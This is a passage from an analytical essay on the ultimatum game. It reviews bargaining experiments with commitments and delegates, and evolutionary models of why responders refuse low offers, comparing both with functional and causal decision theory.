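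Reciprocity and the functional reading need not be rivals, however. Anger at an unfair offer could be the means by which people carry out a policy that is useful overall. Yudkowsky admits that the participants don't know each other's code and so lack the information that his analysis gives to FDT agents. He suggests that people may instead have good intuitions about whom they are likely to meet, or an instinct that evolved because it worked. This version is hard to test, because almost any pattern of refusals might have been useful in some past environment. It is compatible with experiments in which responders refused more unfair offers under time pressure or after drinking alcohol, and accepted more after a ten-minute delay. Those findings count against the idea that people refuse because they have just reasoned their way to a policy. (Other evidence points the opposite way. When researchers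 used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in self-control, people accepted more unfair offers.)

### Commitments and delegates in the laboratory

If a responder can show its threshold to the proposer, even a CDT responder should demand almost everything. Chlaß and Miettinen tested this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each.

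A third of the participants played the ordinary game, in which the responder named a threshold that the proposer couldn't see. In a second group, the responder could first commit to a threshold, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the third group, both players committed at the same time and then saw each other's commitments. Nobody could revoke a commitment.

Selfish responders who could commit should have demanded €10, but no responder did in any round. In the ordinary game, by contrast, seven proposers tried to keep €10 or more, 39 times in all. Responders' commitments averaged about €6.4 across the two commitment groups, and the most common was €6, an equal split. The average probably overstates what responders typed in, because the statistical method treats a commitment of €6 as lying anywhere between €6 and €6.99.

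The next table shows the estimated payoffs at the end of the 16 rounds. The last row adds up to slightly more than €12 because the payoffs are regression estimates rather than plain averages.

| Who could commit | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €12, €0 | €5.91 | €3.63 |
| The responder | €2, €10 | €5.73 | €5.94 |
| Both | €2, €10 | €6.12 | €6.05 |

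Responders earned over €2 more per round when they could commit, and Chlaß and Miettinen detected no loss to proposers. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. In the last rounds, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both players could. Theory predicted no difference, since selfish players who understand the game should always agree. In practice, proposers in the ordinary game have to guess the smallest offer the responder will accept, but they can see it when the responder commits.

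It is unclear whether responders ended up ahead of proposers when only the responders could commit. According to the paper's conclusion, the responders earned more, but its results section reports essentially equal payoffs for the two sides over all 16 rounds. The conclusion may be based on the late-round estimates, which put the responders about 20 cents ahead, compared with a predicted advantage of €8.

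When both sides could commit, the proposers should have held back and matched whatever the responder demanded, but they committed anyway. By the final round, proposers and responders were making indistinguishable commitments, nearly all of them €5 or €6. This is a much better outcome than writers on commitment races fear, but these players had advantages that two unfamiliar agents would lack. They came from one university, an equal split was an obvious focal point for them, and they had up to 15 earlier rounds to learn from clashes. Agreement rose by about two percentage points per round.

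Most responders claimed half of the whole €12, or €6. The bargaining solutions discussed earlier would give them €5, because the proposer would get €2 even without a deal and only the remaining €10 would be split equally.

Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a dislike of inequality can't explain the results alone. A responder who commits first has the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game, so both should have demanded equally large shares, but the responders demanded much less. Chlaß and Miettinen also consider a model in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This model explains the modest demands when only responders commit, but not why some proposers commit to an equal split when they would do better to wait.

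A better explanation may be that players reciprocate when an opponent leaves them good options, or that they care about having equal opportunities as well as equal money. In the ordinary game, the proposer chooses among many divisions and the responder can only say yes or no. A commitment to €6 narrows that gap but still leaves the proposer with something worth choosing. A questionnaire on moral reasoning lends the equal-opportunity explanation some support, since participants who argued in terms of equal rights were more likely to behave as it predicts.

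Players can also commit by having someone else bargain for them. Chlaß and Miettinen report an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which a player could send a delegate to bargain, and the opponent could see the delegate's payment arrangement. Sending a delegate benefited the side that sent one, whether proposer or responder. This matches the theory that a cautious responder can gain from having someone with different incentives bargain for it. The two sides didn't decide simultaneously, so delegates couldn't cause a clash of commitments.

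In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen also describe, responders chose both a threshold and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the threshold credible. But responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, although this knowledge should matter a great deal to a player who wants to avoid a clash.

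### Noise can keep refusal alive

Evolutionary models replace reasoning with selection. Each player follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common because their users have more offspring or others imitate them. *Learning to Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) showed that selection need not remove every responder who refuses money.

Their simplest model has two possible offers, one fair and one low. The argument is easy to follow if these are $5 and $1.

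1. Suppose that nearly all proposers offer $5. A responder who would refuse $1 seldom has to. If one offer in a hundred is low, the habit costs it a cent per game on average.
2. Selection against refusing is therefore very weak. Mistakes, experiments and newcomers who don't yet know the game can keep a supply of refusers in the population.
3. A proposer who tries $1 keeps $9 if the responder accepts. As long as more than four-ninths of responders refuse, it averages less than $5, so proposers go on offering $5.

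The population can settle in this state if there is enough noise among the responders compared with the proposers. Noise among proposers makes the state harder to sustain, because each stray offer of $1 costs the refusers money. When the low offer is $1, responders have to change strategy at random about 18 times as often as proposers for the equal split to survive. When it is $3, about four and a half times as often is enough, because it takes fewer refusers to deter that offer. This assumes that random changes are rare and equally likely to lead to either strategy. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson argued that responders may well be the noisier side, because people take less care over choices that hardly affect what they earn.

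Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on a non-credible threat to refuse low offers, but in the evolutionary model such a threat can persist without anyone finding it credible, as long as players rarely have to carry it out. A responder who refuses low offers in this population earns slightly less than one who accepts everything, because its threshold has no effect on the offers it receives. An FDT responder, by contrast, refuses because it expects its policy to bring it better offers.

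### When proposers know a responder's past

In the model in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), refusing low offers benefits the individual responder. Each player plays both roles and has a usual offer and a threshold below which it refuses. If proposers know nothing about responders, evolution drives offers and thresholds towards zero. But suppose a proposer sometimes knows the smallest offer the responder has accepted before, and offers that amount if it is below the proposer's usual offer. Proposers also occasionally offer slightly less than usual, which reveals who will accept less. If proposers have this information often enough, offers and thresholds both evolve towards half of the sum.

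A small example shows how little information a firm responder may need. Suppose proposers usually offer $5, but offer $1 to anyone they know to have accepted $1, and that this knowledge reaches them with probability *w*. In a fraction *e* of games, the proposer offers $1 regardless. A responder with a threshold of $5 then averages 5(1 − *e*), and one who accepts everything averages (1 − *e*)(5 − 4*w*) + *e*. The firm responder does better when

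$$4w(1 - e) > e, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \frac{e}{4(1 - e)}$$

*w* has to exceed only about 3% if a tenth of games bring a low offer regardless, but 25% if half of them do.

Of the evolutionary models, this one comes closest to the situation of an FDT responder whose proposer can predict it. Reputation takes the place of prediction, since a proposer who knows a responder's record treats the responder according to its policy. But ordinary causation explains the whole effect. A CDT player who expected many more games would also refuse low offers to protect its record, so the model can't be used to distinguish the two theories.

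Firmness leads to $5 here and not to $9 because a proposer in the model lowers its offer to a responder known to be lenient but never raises it above its usual amount for one known to be demanding. A responder therefore can't win $9 by insisting on it. The CDT proposer in the earlier analysis had no such limit on its offers.

### Players who offer what they would accept

In *Empathy Leads to Fairness* (2002), Page and Nowak assumed that players offer the smallest amount they would accept, so a single number sets both a player's offer and the least they accept. They found that evolution then leads to fair offers, even if proposers know nothing about the responder's past.

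Comparing two types of player makes the mechanism visible. Let each pair play twice, once in each role. Two players of the same type always agree and collect $10 each over the two games, whatever their number is. This is the tie that copies face. But suppose a player whose number is $2 meets one whose number is $4. When the first proposes, the second refuses. When the second proposes, the first accepts, so the first gets $4 and the second keeps $6. Let *f* be the share of $4 players in the population. They average more than the $2 players if

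$$10f + 6(1 - f) > 4f + 10(1 - f), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad f > 0.4$$

In general, the type with the higher number *h* does better once its share of the population exceeds *h*/10, whatever the lower number is. For any *h* below $5, less than half of the population is enough. Above $5, the higher type needs a majority and the lower type has the easier task. Random changes in the population's make-up therefore tend to carry it towards $5 from both sides. (In whole dollars, $4 and $5 are evenly matched.)

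Selection can thus break a tie that FDT leaves unbroken for copies, but only because players with different numbers meet and fail to agree, which never happens between copies. The result also depends heavily on each player using the same number for its offer and its threshold. Otherwise, a player could offer $4 and accept as little as $1. In an even mixture of $2 and $4 players, this player would average $9 over the two games, compared with $8 for a $4 player and $7 for a $2 player.

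### Meeting one's own kind

Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), studied what happens when players meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. His main bargaining example is simpler than the ultimatum game. Both players name a demand at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole.

Suppose the possible demands are one third, one half and two thirds. With random meetings, a population can get stuck in a mixture of half modest players and half greedy ones, who each average one third of the sum. Someone who demands half then gets it only from the modest players, for an average of one quarter, so fair players can't gain a foothold. Now let each player meet its own type with extra probability *c*, and otherwise someone at random. Greedy players clash with each other more often, and fair players find each other.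 A rare fair player averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which beats one third if *c* is above one sixth. A modest amount of correlation is enough to destroy the unfair mixture.

The same reasoning does not carry over to the ultimatum game, because a $9 to $1 split wastes no money, whereas greedy players in Skyrms's game waste money when they meet. Take a population in which everyone offers $1 out of $10 and accepts anything, with each role equally likely. They average $5 a game. A rare newcomer who offers $5 and refuses $1 also averages $5 with its own kind. With the others it averages only $2.50, since it keeps $5 as proposer and gets nothing as responder, so it earns less than they do unless correlation is perfect.

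Correlation can help the newcomer if an extra dollar matters less to a player that already has more. If reproductive success grows with the square root of the money, the newcomer starts to spread once the extra chance of meeting its own kind exceeds about 79%. For a newcomer that offers $5 but accepts $1, the threshold is only about 62%. Selection among relatives or neighbours therefore favours generous offers at a lower correlation than it needs to favour refusing low ones. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether its opponent is a copy has a reason to offer more but no reason to refuse a low offer.
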